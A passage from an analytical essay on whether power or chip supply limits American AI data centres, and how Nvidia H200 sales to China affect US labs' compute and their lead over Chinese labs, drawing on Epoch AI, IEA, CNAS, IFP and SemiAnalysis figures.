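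A cloud company that wants more wafers has an incentive to tell TSMC that chips are its only constraint. Its plans from five or six years earlier, in 2020 or 2021, also predate ChatGPT, so they are unlikely to have allowed for the AI boom. But Wei had a good reason to check, since TSMC's new factories would be worth much less if its customers couldn't power the chips. After inspecting American power supplies, TSMC still reported in October that chip demand exceeded supply.

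The two OpenAI statements are consistent because AI chips require memory. Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again, and Lightcap said it had been power in the past.

Many other executives were vaguer. In early 2026, Google's Sundar Pichai, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Meta's Susan Li all said they were short of supply or capacity, which could mean chips, power or buildings. In October 2025, just before Nadella complained about power, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Hood, said demand exceeded supply. She said the same in October 2026, after most of the industry had begun to complain about chips.

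Grandhi, an analyst at the data firm GlobalData, differs from the others in the table. Davison (2026), in *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race*, quotes him as saying that "power, not chips, is now the binding constraint". His reason was that the profits of Constellation Energy, a power company, had grown by 1,248 percent. But the same article reports that profits at Micron, which makes memory chips, grew by 1,398 percent, so the same reasoning would make memory the constraint. Grandhi also said that hyperscalers had made the point about power on recent earnings calls, and that memory and advanced chip capacity were sold out.

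### The picture in late 2026

Microsoft's results for the quarter to September 2026 suggest that it was still short of finished data centres. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports that the company's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood said the shortfall was partly due to delays in capacity that other companies were supposed to deliver, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. The delays show that Microsoft was waiting for more than its own chip orders, but they don't show that electricity was the cause, because that kind of capacity can also be late for lack of builders or chips.

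Herrera also reports that Meta raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $145 billion, and that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together expected to spend more than $700 billion. These figures are poor evidence of whether electricity or chip supply has been the limit, because the money pays for both chips and buildings, and part of it only covers higher memory prices.

Nvidia and TSMC still expected a chip shortage through 2027. In a mid-November update listed on *Our latest work*, Epoch AI also described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply.

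Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published the same month, blames shortages of chip packaging and memory as well as slow grid connections and scarce power equipment. The IEA also warns that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, and that developers will not build them all. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, however, presents the outlook as evidence that the real bottleneck is power grids and not chips.

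The agency had taken the same view in June. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and packaging on a single timeline of bottlenecks. It doesn't rank them by how much they hold back any particular company, and the ranking would probably differ between companies.

### Is power a hard limit or a cost?

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power shortages will probably delay American data centres by months, not years. Its main argument is that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so tripling the cost of power would add only about 18 percent to their combined cost. A company that can afford the chips will pay that to get them running sooner.

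Epoch AI also disputes the idea that Americans have forgotten how to build power plants. American power supply was flat for decades, but so were real electricity prices, which suggests that nobody needed much more. For the next few years, it assumes that AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than the 30 to 80 gigawatts it considers likely, and looks for ways to supply it:

- **Gas:** GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030.
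- **Solar:** At the 2024 rate of installation, new panels could support about 40 gigawatts of data centres over five years.
- **Demand response:** Data centres could use the grid's spare capacity if they cut back at the busiest hours. One study found room for 76 gigawatts if they reduced their consumption over the year by 0.25 percent.

The gas figure overstates the power available to American users. Epoch AI notes that American customers provide only 20 to 40 percent of the turbine makers' revenue, and that planners can count on only about 80 percent of a gas plant's capacity at peak times. That leaves roughly 32 to 64 gigawatts for all American uses, including homes and factories, unless AI companies outbid foreign buyers. Even with the lower gas figure, the three sources add up to more than 100 gigawatts, but nearly half of that comes from demand response, which no one has tried on close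 to that scale. Google has agreed to demand response in Indiana and Tennessee.

Others see electricity as a much harder limit. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* says a data centre can be running in a year while its power supply could take a decade, and concludes that nobody can build the infrastructure fast enough.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are nearly as pessimistic about the grid. They calculate that by 2027 it will have no spare capacity for new data centres after covering peak demand and required reserves. New gas plants will add less than 10 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 2027, and solar adds less dependable capacity than its size suggests because all the panels produce at the same hours. They also describe utilities that promise a data centre 500 megawatts for 2027, then delay it until 2029.

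But they don't expect this to stop data centres from being built. They forecast that the United States will add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and that well over half of the new ones from 2028 will generate their own power. AI labs have already started to do this. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas with no grid connection, powered by more than 500 gas engines, and Anthropic's main Texas campus will have more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation.

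The IEA gives the best reasons to doubt that on-site power can solve the problem, though it wasn't replying to Epoch AI. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Because turbines are scarce, the IEA is not convinced that on-site power is faster than connecting to the grid. It expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2030, whereas Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that on-site power could pass 40 gigawatts in the United States alone by 2028. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the IEA's figures, says that developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but have only 5.6 gigawatts under construction.

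Part of the disagreement is about how reliable a data centre has to be. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta aims to keep many of its own AI data centres running only 99 percent of the time, which allows more than three days of outages a year, and that these centres have no backup generators. A company that accepts this needs fewer spare generators than the IEA assumes. OpenAI doesn't seem to have accepted that much downtime in Texas. Five hundred engines of 4.25 megawatts each provide about 2.1 gigawatts, about 50 percent more than the computing equipment needs, though some of the extra power has to run the cooling.

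The other part is about equipment. The IEA's doubts about speed rest on the shortage of gas turbines, but OpenAI's campus runs on engines. In another study, SemiAnalysis found 12 suppliers that had each sold more than 400 megawatts of on-site gas generation to American data centres. This is good evidence that the turbine shortage isn't a hard limit, although SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and outsiders can't easily check it. In the same study, SemiAnalysis acknowledges that on-site power often costs much more than grid power and that permits have delayed at least one of OpenAI's large Stargate sites. Epoch AI's argument addresses the cost, but it addresses the permit delays less well, because paying more doesn't necessarily get a permit sooner.

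Both sides can be right because they are considering different time spans. Epoch AI puts the wait for a small gas turbine at 18 to 24 months, compared with 36 to 48 for a large plant. A data centre takes one to three years to build, so a developer who orders generators at the start may lose only a few months. A developer who trusted a utility's promise and finds out late that the power isn't coming could lose two years. With several years to plan, developers can mostly solve a power shortage by spending more, but they can't solve it within a few months because no price will get a generator ordered, delivered and permitted in time.

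Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for the power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the companies building the largest data centres are the best able to buy their own generators, so the record may be a poor guide to how a smaller cloud company that depends on its local utility is faring.

### Which companies were power-bound, and when?

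In early 2024, chip supply limited American AI more than electricity did, because shortages of packaging and memory kept the H100 sold out. The case for electricity as the main limit is stronger later that year, after demand for Hopper chips began to fade, but the public evidence about individual companies is weak.

The view that electricity was the main limit fits Microsoft well in late 2025, and the unsold H200s suggest that Microsoft was not alone. But Google was short of chips at the time, at least of its own, because TSMC couldn't provide all the packaging it had asked for. Customers were also waiting for 3.6 million Blackwells. Some may have lacked a building to put them in, but it would be surprising if most did. Power was probably the main limit for some of the largest companies in 2025, but probably not for American AI as a whole.

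The evidence for a chip shortage is much stronger for 2026. Running all 3.6 million of those Blackwells would take about 6.5 gigawatts, less than a third of the data-centre capacity that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add that year. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia kept taking orders and because Google's and Amazon's chips and ordinary cloud servers need space too, but it suggests that there was room for much of the backlog. Elon Musk said in February that xAI would take as many chips as its suppliers would give it, and xAI had been unusually quick to install its own gas turbines.

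Even a company that named chips as its bottleneck could be waiting for data centres to be finished. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene, Texas, by April 2026, out of more than 9 planned by 2029, and six more American sites were under construction. OpenAI could have used more chips immediately in rented data centres, but not at the unfinished sites. Microsoft's late deliveries in October are another reason not to conclude that chip supply was holding back the whole industry.

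The two shortages also affect each other. CNAS points out that a company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Power worries in 2024 and 2025 may therefore have made the chip shortage of 2026 worse. Late chips can also ease the power shortage by giving builders and utilities time to catch up.

Power could become the more common limit again. *The IEA Weighs in* gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines, so investment today could expand memory supply before it expands the grid. But SK Hynix has effectively sold its memory through 2029, and AI labs can get gas engines much sooner than large turbines.

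## If electricity is the limit, does a chip sold to China still cost American labs anything?

If American companies can't power the chips they already have, losing some to China shouldn't hurt them. This argument would seem to help Nvidia, but neither it nor its allies appear to have made it outright. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) comes closest. It opposes the bill, which would put American buyers first, partly on the grounds that electricity increasingly limits American AI more than chips do.

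Brookings relies on two remarks from earnings calls in October 2025. Amazon's Andy Jassy said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's Amy Hood said the company had for years been short of "the space or the power", not processors. Brookings concludes that Washington should concentrate on energy, among other things, but it does not conclude that chip exports do Americans no harm. If CNAS is right about 2026, the bottleneck moved to chips within months of Jassy's remark.

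Jensen Huang came close to making this argument in April 2026, when he told Patel that the United States was "limited by energy". He went on to say that the country must keep energy from becoming a bottleneck. In the same interview he said, "We have a shortage of GPUs", meaning the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. He did not say that the power shortage made exports harmless. That claim is an inference from remarks like his, and it is partly right.

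### A one-gigawatt example

A company can run all the chips it owns or as many as it can power, whichever is fewer. If each B200 needs 2 kilowatts, a company with one gigawatt for its computing equipment can power 500,000 of them.

Suppose Nvidia makes 100,000 H200s for China. If each one displaces three-quarters of a B200, American buyers get up to 75,000 fewer B200s. The table shows what happens if the whole shortfall falls on this one company.

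| B200s owned without the sale | Running without the sale | B200s owned after the sale | Running after the sale | Running chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 500,000 | 525,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 540,000 | 500,000 | 465,000 | 465,000 | 35,000 |
| 450,000 | 450,000 | 375,000 | 375,000 | 75,000 |

Suppose a company has enough electricity to run 500,000 chips, and sales to China reduce its supply by 75,000. If it would otherwise have had 600,000 chips, the loss comes entirely from the 100,000 it would have kept in storage. If it would have had 540,000, only 40,000 were spare, so it loses 35,000 chips that it could have run. A power limit fully protects a company only if its surplus is at least as large as the loss.

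Large surpluses of chips are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware in a leading data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, so 100,000 idle B200s would cost more than $5 billion. A company might end up with that many because a building was finished late, but it would be unlikely to plan for that.

The results also depend on what the gigawatt includes. Nvidia's figure of 1.8 kilowatts per B200 covers only the server. Epoch AI estimates that switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14 percent, which brings the figure to 2.0 kilowatts. So 2 kilowatts per B200 is about right if the gigawatt includes only computing equipment.

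If the gigawatt covers all the power the site draws, cooling and electrical losses add another 40 percent at peak. Each B200 then takes almost 2.9 kilowatts, and only about 350,000 fit. A company with 450,000 chips would have 100,000 to spare and would lose nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer rack systems need less power, 2.44 times the chip's own rating. At that rate, about 410,000 B200s fit, and the same company loses 35,000. Its loss could therefore be 75,000, 35,000 or zero, depending on whether its gigawatt includes cooling and electrical losses and which servers it buys.

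These are all maximum ratings, and real consumption is usually lower. *From Chips to Grids*, a European study by interface, reports that clusters shared by several clients often run at only 30 to 40 percent utilisation and that their operators often leave contracted grid capacity unused. Such a cloud company could install more chips than the ratings suggest, as long as it could keep them from all peaking at once. A lab training a large model probably has less room to do this because it keeps most of its chips busy at the same time.

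A company can also run more chips at lower power. Nvidia's manual for the B200 server shows that the server can keep operating with each chip limited to 800 watts instead of 1,000. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists 5,000 dense FP8 teraflops for a version of the B200 set to 1,200 watts and 4,500 for one set to 1,000 watts. The lower-power version does about 8 percent more arithmetic per watt. Most of that gain disappears if the rest of the server draws as much power as before, so this is a poor use for a large surplus of chips.

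### Replacing old chips

The example so far treats all of a company's chips as identical. In practice, a company with no spare power can still run a new chip by switching off older ones.

Nvidia rates a server with eight H200s at 10.2 kilowatts, which is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 1.5 with the equipment outside the server. At the higher figure, 100,000 H200s draw 150 megawatts, the same as 75,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each.

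The B200s would do about 338 exaflops of FP8 arithmetic (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), and the H200s they replace did 198. The swap would therefore add about 140 exaflops, while installing the B200s in empty powered space would add all 338. If the B200s are sold to China instead, a power-bound company that planned this swap loses about 41 percent as much computing power as a company with empty powered space would.

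Each newly made H200 sold to China could deprive Americans of 1.7 times the computing power that China gains. If the American buyer would only have used its B200s to replace old H200s, the ratio falls to 0.7. It falls by exactly one because the buyer keeps an old H200 running for every new one that goes to China.

If a new chip does r times as much work per watt as the chip it would replace, a lab that is short of power and doesn't get the new chip still bears 1 − 1/r of the loss it would bear without a power limit. That share grows as the new chip's efficiency advantage grows.

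| New chip and the one it replaces | Work per watt, new chip relative to old | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| B200 for H200, FP8 ratings | 1.7 times | 41% |
| Rubin for B200, FP8 ratings | 3.1 times | 68% |
| Rubin for H200, FP8 ratings | 5.3 times | 81% |
| Blackwell for Hopper, Huang in August 2025 | 10 times | 90% |
| Blackwell for Hopper, Huang in April 2026 | 35 to 50 times | 97 to 98% |

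The Rubin rows use Nvidia's assumption of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, which seems to include power for the whole data centre, so they probably understate Rubin's advantage. Huang's figures are for running models on Nvidia's newest systems, so they are a poor guide to training, and he had an incentive to choose flattering examples. But Nvidia can't easily claim both that a Blackwell does 35 times as much per watt as a Hopper and that a company short of power would lose little by going without a Blackwell.

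Replacing old chips with new ones adds less for work limited purely by memory speed. A B200 reads 8 terabytes a second and an H200 reads 4.8, so 75,000 B200s together are only a quarter faster than the 100,000 H200s they replace. For such work, the swap adds a fifth of what the B200s would add in new space. The two groups also hold nearly the same amount of memory. Depending on the work, a company that loses its replacement chips could lose anything from a fifth of their value to nearly all of it.

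American companies have plenty of old chips to replace. IFP cites an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025. If three-quarters of them are in the United States, they draw about 4.8 gigawatts, enough for 2.4 million B200s. By retiring those older chips, American companies could have installed two-thirds of the 3.6 million Blackwells on backorder without any new electricity.

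Cloud companies had little financial reason to replace H200s with B200s in early 2026. At $4 an hour each, 100,000 H200s in constant use would earn about $3.5 billion a year. CNAS cites an index that put the rent for a B200 at just over $5 an hour in March. At that rate, 75,000 B200s would earn $3.3 billion a year. The two rents come from different sources, so the small gap between the totals isn't meaningful, but a cloud company wouldn't spend about $4 billion on new hardware to earn roughly the same rent. IFP reports that Google's executives have said even the company's eight-year-old TPUs are fully in use.

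A lab that wants as much computing power as possible from its own site has a better reason to replace old chips with new ones, and that reason gets stronger as the chips age. Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, a four-year-old chip needs almost four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work.

An older building may also be unable to cool the new chips, because a B200 runs hotter than an H200. Nvidia designed a 700-watt version, the B100, for owners of such buildings. Lockwood explains that it fits into servers built for the H100 without any redesign of their power or cooling.

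### Other places to use the chips

A company with no power left at its American sites can install chips abroad. CNAS says most American chip exports go to data centres that American firms are building in other countries. It also says executives who call chips their tightest limit are already taking those sites into account. So a shortage of electricity in Virginia or Texas doesn't necessarily leave an American company short of electricity overall.

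Some foreign sites are very large. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. By the figures above, the cluster would have room for at least 350,000 B200s, several times the 75,000 in the example. Foreign projects can also run late, and they need American export permission for the chips. CNAS warns that restricting sales to allied countries could make powered data centres the main limit again.

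Companies can also generate electricity on site, and surplus chips make that worth the expense. Even at 50 cents a kilowatt-hour, several times what American factories usually pay, a B200 and its share of the cooling would use less than $1.50 of electricity an hour, while the chip rents for about $5 an hour. A company that leaves B200s idle is therefore much more likely to be waiting for generators, permits or construction than for cheaper electricity. Huang told Patel that the shortage of plumbers and electricians was the hardest to fix.

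Until the power arrives, the company can keep the chips in storage, as Microsoft was doing in late 2025. Zuhair's Wccftech article *Microsoft CEO Doesn't Want to Buy NVIDIA's AI GPUs "Beyond One Generation"* quotes Satya Nadella as saying of chips that Microsoft couldn't plug in, "that is my problem today". He blamed a lack of "warm shells", or buildings ready for chips.

Stored chips become useful once the building opens. Suppose the company with 600,000 B200s gets another 200 megawatts next year, enough to run all of them. If sales to China leave it 75,000 chips short, it can run just as many chips this year but 75,000 fewer next year, unless Nvidia delivers the missing chips before the power arrives. If the building is six months from opening, a nine-month delivery delay reduces the company's computing power for three months.

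Chips also become outdated in storage. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI gives, a chip released a year later would do about 40 percent more with the same electricity. The headline of Zuhair's article suggests that Nadella was reluctant to buy too much of any single generation. A company expecting a long wait for power would probably postpone its order rather than store the chips.

A company that can't power its chips could also resell them, or Nvidia could redirect them before they ship, as Huang says it sometimes does when a buyer's data centre isn't ready. The chips therefore tend to go to a company that can power them.

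### One power-bound company and the whole country

In a simplified example, America has only two AI companies, each with enough electricity to run 500,000 B200s. One owns 600,000 and the other owns 400,000. Together they have enough electricity for all one million chips, but only 900,000 run if the chips stay where they are.

If the company with 600,000 chips loses 75,000 of them, 900,000 chips still run across both companies, but if the company with 400,000 loses them, only 825,000 do. However, if Nvidia would have sent the surplus 100,000 to the company with empty space, all million chips would have run. The country would then have 75,000 fewer running chips, whichever company's order was cut.

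A sale to China leaves American companies with the same number of running chips only if the company that loses the chips has a surplus and nobody else can use that surplus. One company having chips in storage, as Microsoft did in 2025, doesn't establish both conditions. The country as a whole is limited by power only if American companies together have more chips than they have powered space for, even after moving chips to wherever there is room.

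If one customer lacks the power to run its Nvidia chips, another could probably use them, because Nvidia has a long list of orders. In October 2025 the company expected to sell $500 billion of Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025 and 2026. IFP reports that by March 2026 Huang was forecasting at least $1 trillion through 2027 and said "we are going to be short".

A long queue for chips doesn't prove that every buyer has the electricity to run them. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion of hardware would draw about 33 gigawatts for the servers alone, or 53 with networking and cooling. If three-quarters of it went to the United States, American sites would need about 40 gigawatts over three years, not counting Google's and Amazon's own chips. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts.

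SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 21 gigawatts of data centres in 2026. On those numbers, power would be tight. Some customers have probably ordered chips that they won't be able to plug in on time, though it would be surprising if most had.

Nvidia's sales support this. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110 percent higher than a year earlier. Customers can store some chips, but they are unlikely to have doubled their spending if they had nowhere to run them. Nvidia evidently did not expect electricity to stop its customers from buying, either. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion and that it had raised its forecast for the following fiscal year.

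### What a power limit does to each side's case

A power limit most strengthens Nvidia's case for selling to China when the chips are H200s already in stock. A gigawatt of computing equipment can run about 667,000 H200s or 500,000 B200s, but the B200s would do 70 percent more arithmetic in total. A company with no electricity to spare would therefore want the B200s, and might turn down an H200 even at a good price. Nvidia still had 700,000 H200s left, and according to IFP's industry sources, some customers could buy H200s for as little as $17,000 to $19,000, well below the $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying.

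Huang told Patel that a buyer with unlimited electricity doesn't need to care about performance per watt and can use old chips. He was describing China, where he said some data centres stood empty but fully powered. The same reasoning applies to an American company with an empty, powered building and a long wait for Blackwells. Selling existing H200s to China can still leave that company with less computing power, even if many of its competitors are limited by electricity.

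Nvidia's case is much weaker for newly made H200s. The memory and factory capacity used to make them could have gone into Blackwells and Rubins, the chips a company short of electricity wants most. Such a company may lose nothing at first from a missed delivery, but it can't replace its older chips as planned, and it may not have enough chips when its next building opens.

CNAS, one of the critics, claims that each chip sold to China is one fewer for Americans. Even if that is true, Americans may not lose the same amount of computing power, because chips need electricity to run. If electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, as CNAS itself says, many chips sold to China in those years would have reduced American computing power by less than a one-for-one count implies.

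Even a fairly small share of buyers without enough power would change IFP's conclusion that America loses more than China gains. If three-quarters of the displaced B200s would have gone to Americans, the American loss is 1.3 times China's gain, but that figure assumes every American buyer could have run its chips. If 22 percent of those American-bound B200s would have sat in storage, the loss equals the gain, and at 50 percent the loss is only about 0.6 times the gain. These are immediate losses, and they grow later if the stored chips would have gone into service before Nvidia could replace them.

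### How power shortages affect later chip supply

CNAS describes a feedback in which companies short of power order fewer chips and factories then expand less. In the short run, this can reduce how much computing power American labs lose to exports. If American orders fall far enough to leave factory lines idle, Nvidia can use those lines to make chips for China without taking any from American buyers. Chinese orders might even persuade chipmakers to keep investing.

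TSMC's 3nm lines had spare capacity in early 2025 but were full by the end of the year. A company that had cut its chip orders because it expected to have no electricity could then have had electricity but no chips.

Whether that happens again depends on which shortage ends first. Huang thinks the chip industry can fix its shortages in two or three years, while energy will take longer. If he is right, electricity will limit more American companies late in the decade, and sales to China will take less computing power from them. But companies can usually get a small gas turbine sooner than anyone can build a chip factory. If American companies order too few chips now and then find electricity faster than they expected, each newly made chip sold to China will take more computing power from them.

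## If no American chip is displaced, what do the sales still change?

The sales still shrink American labs' lead over Chinese labs. Suppose American AI labs have 100 units of computing power and Chinese labs have 10. If Nvidia's suppliers make 10 more units for China without delaying any American order, the American labs still have 100 units, but their lead falls from ten times the Chinese labs' total to five times.

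The table adds two cases in which the 10 units come out of American supply.

| Source of China's 10 units | American units running | Chinese units running | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional production | 100 before and after | 10, then 20 | 10 times, then 5 |
| American supply, and the buyers had power for them | 100, then 90 | 10, then 20 | 10 times, then 4.5 |
| American supply, but the buyers had no power for them | 90 before and after | 10, then 20 | 9 times, then 4.5 |

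The American lead falls to about half in every case, so displacement makes little difference to it. In the last row, American labs lose no compute immediately because they lack the electricity to run more chips, but chips that would have sat in an American warehouse now run in China. For the same reason, the Americans can't restore their lead by buying more chips. So the electricity limit is a reply to the objection that sales take compute from American labs, but it strengthens the objection that they add to China's, at least if China can power the chips.

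### Can China power more chips?

China can almost certainly power the chips it buys. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030.

Data centres use little of China's electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis study (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China and 56 in the United States. Running at full power all year, the Chinese data centres would use about 2 percent of China's 2025 electricity generation, compared with about 11 percent for the American ones in the United States. These national totals don't show whether a particular data centre can get a grid connection.

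Construction speed is better evidence. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders are largely free of power constraints and routinely finish 100-megawatt sites in under a year. A million H200s would need about 2.1 gigawatts, including cooling, while Chinese developers have about 20 gigawatts of new sites with delivery dates.

Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said in November that Chinese regions with cheap power lack customers, while regions with customers lack power (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). This mismatch is probably a bigger problem for running finished models than for training them, which can be done far from customers.

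### Does China already have a surplus of computing power?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that supports the H200 sales, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* that China doesn't need the H200 to compete. It says China has spare capacity and about a quarter of the world's total, compared with 44 percent for the United States.

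That quarter is close to China's share of the data-centre power that SemiAnalysis tracks, which includes power for ordinary cloud servers. China's share of AI chips is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while five American hyperscalers owned more than 70 percent. Smuggled chips would add about 3 points to the Chinese share, and chips rented abroad would add more.

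There is evidence of idle Chinese data centres, though. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China has more than 500 AI computing centres and that they use only about 30 percent of their computing power on average. In one new hall in the west, built for 100,000 Chinese chips, less than a fifth of the racks are filled.

张 of Tencent Cloud explains the 30 percent figure as the product of two numbers: the chips are on average about half loaded, and they work at about 60 percent of their rated efficiency. It therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the chips are switched off. Only the first shortfall is spare capacity in the usual sense, since chips run below their rated speed in every country. Utilisation also varies widely. According to the article that quotes him, it is 90 to 95 percent at leading platforms and 20 to 30 percent at many small and medium-sized centres.

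China's idle computing capacity is mostly lower-end. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers for the idle capacity, and reports that advanced capacity is short. Alibaba's chief executive has said that hardly a card in its cloud is idle. ITIF itself writes that Chinese companies strongly want the H200, which suggests they have no surplus of comparable chips.

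China has spare buildings and weak chips, but too few good chips. Half-empty data halls with power make an exported H200 more useful to China, because there is already a place to install it.

### How far could exports narrow the lead?

The best-known estimate, from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), is that exporting the B30A would cut the American lead over China in computing power added in 2026 from 31 times to less than four times. The B30A is a proposed Blackwell chip for China with half the performance of Nvidia's top Blackwell, the B300.

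IFP assumes that American companies design chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s that year and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumes that the United States gets three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and its allies get the rest. IFP then calculates the lead with elastic supply, where factories make additional chips for China, and with inelastic supply, where the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to other customers.

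| Chips going to China | Lead if supply is elastic | Lead if supply is inelastic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of American chips, all smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all American companies' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the elastic column, American companies lose no chips, but the US lead still falls from 31 to 4 when Nvidia sells China 26 percent of its planned output. If supply were inelastic, the same sales would also reduce Americans' new computing power by about a sixth, but that would lower the lead only a little further, from 4.0 to 3.3. China's gain affects the lead much more than the American loss does because China starts with so little. In IFP's example, exports multiply China's new computing power nearly eightfold.

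The headline comparison slightly overstates how much exports reduce the lead because it starts from a world with no smuggling. Smuggling alone brings the lead down to between 11 and 12, which is a more realistic starting point.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, compares Huawei with Nvidia rather than comparing countries. McGuire estimates that Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This is with generous assumptions about Huawei's output, which grows from 800,000 chips in 2025 to two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million chips to about 10 million over the same period, and its chips improve faster.

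McGuire concludes that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If four Chinese companies split the chips evenly and each put its share in a single data centre, each centre would be almost three times as powerful as the largest that existed when McGuire wrote.

### What has happened to these forecasts?

The large exports never happened. Trump declined to approve the B30A, and Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China came to at most about 120,000 chips by late October 2026, 4 percent of McGuire's three million. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) had argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the model, and that Washington might follow a big announcement with few licences. Sales did stay small, though Beijing had at least as much to do with that as Washington.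 Phillips-Robins also pointed out that the first few hundred thousand H200s would partly replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled or rented, so even the relative loss from small sales is less than the chip count suggests.

Huawei has made more chips than most analysts expected. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025, the number McGuire had treated as an aggressive assumption, and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. But these chips are weak. Together they have the computing power of only 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output equals 23 million. Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, almost exactly what McGuire forecast.

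Huawei may find even this hard to repeat. Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Of that year's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half use slower memory that isn't HBM. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect the company to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

With Epoch AI's production estimates, IFP's method gives the US about 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, rather than 31 times, before counting exports or smuggling. The ratio is lower because Huawei is on course to produce about twice as much computing power as IFP assumed, while Nvidia is on course to produce only about 40 percent more. Counting the licensed H200s that were sold lowers the ratio slightly, to about 19. It would have fallen to about 13 if all 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had entered the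 mainland.

### The case for selling anyway

Supporters of the sales mostly accept that China gains computing power, but they think refusing to sell would hurt the United States more in the long run.

ITIF argues that Nvidia's Chinese revenue pays for American research and takes money from Chinese rivals. It also wants Chinese developers to keep using CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. Moving to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, is slow and expensive, and a company that has moved may never switch back. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) focuses more on the risk in other countries. Huawei's devices are already common in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so if its AI chips come close to Nvidia's, buyers there may choose Huawei for everything.

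The software argument is the strongest of these, and some of the best support for it comes from Epoch AI, which is otherwise skeptical of Huawei's prospects. Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia chips have to run their models on Huawei's. As they find faults in CANN, Huawei's chip software, Huawei can fix them and learn what its next chip needs. This process has barely started. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, describes the same split in July 2026. Still, a ban gives Chinese labs a reason to put up with CANN until it improves.

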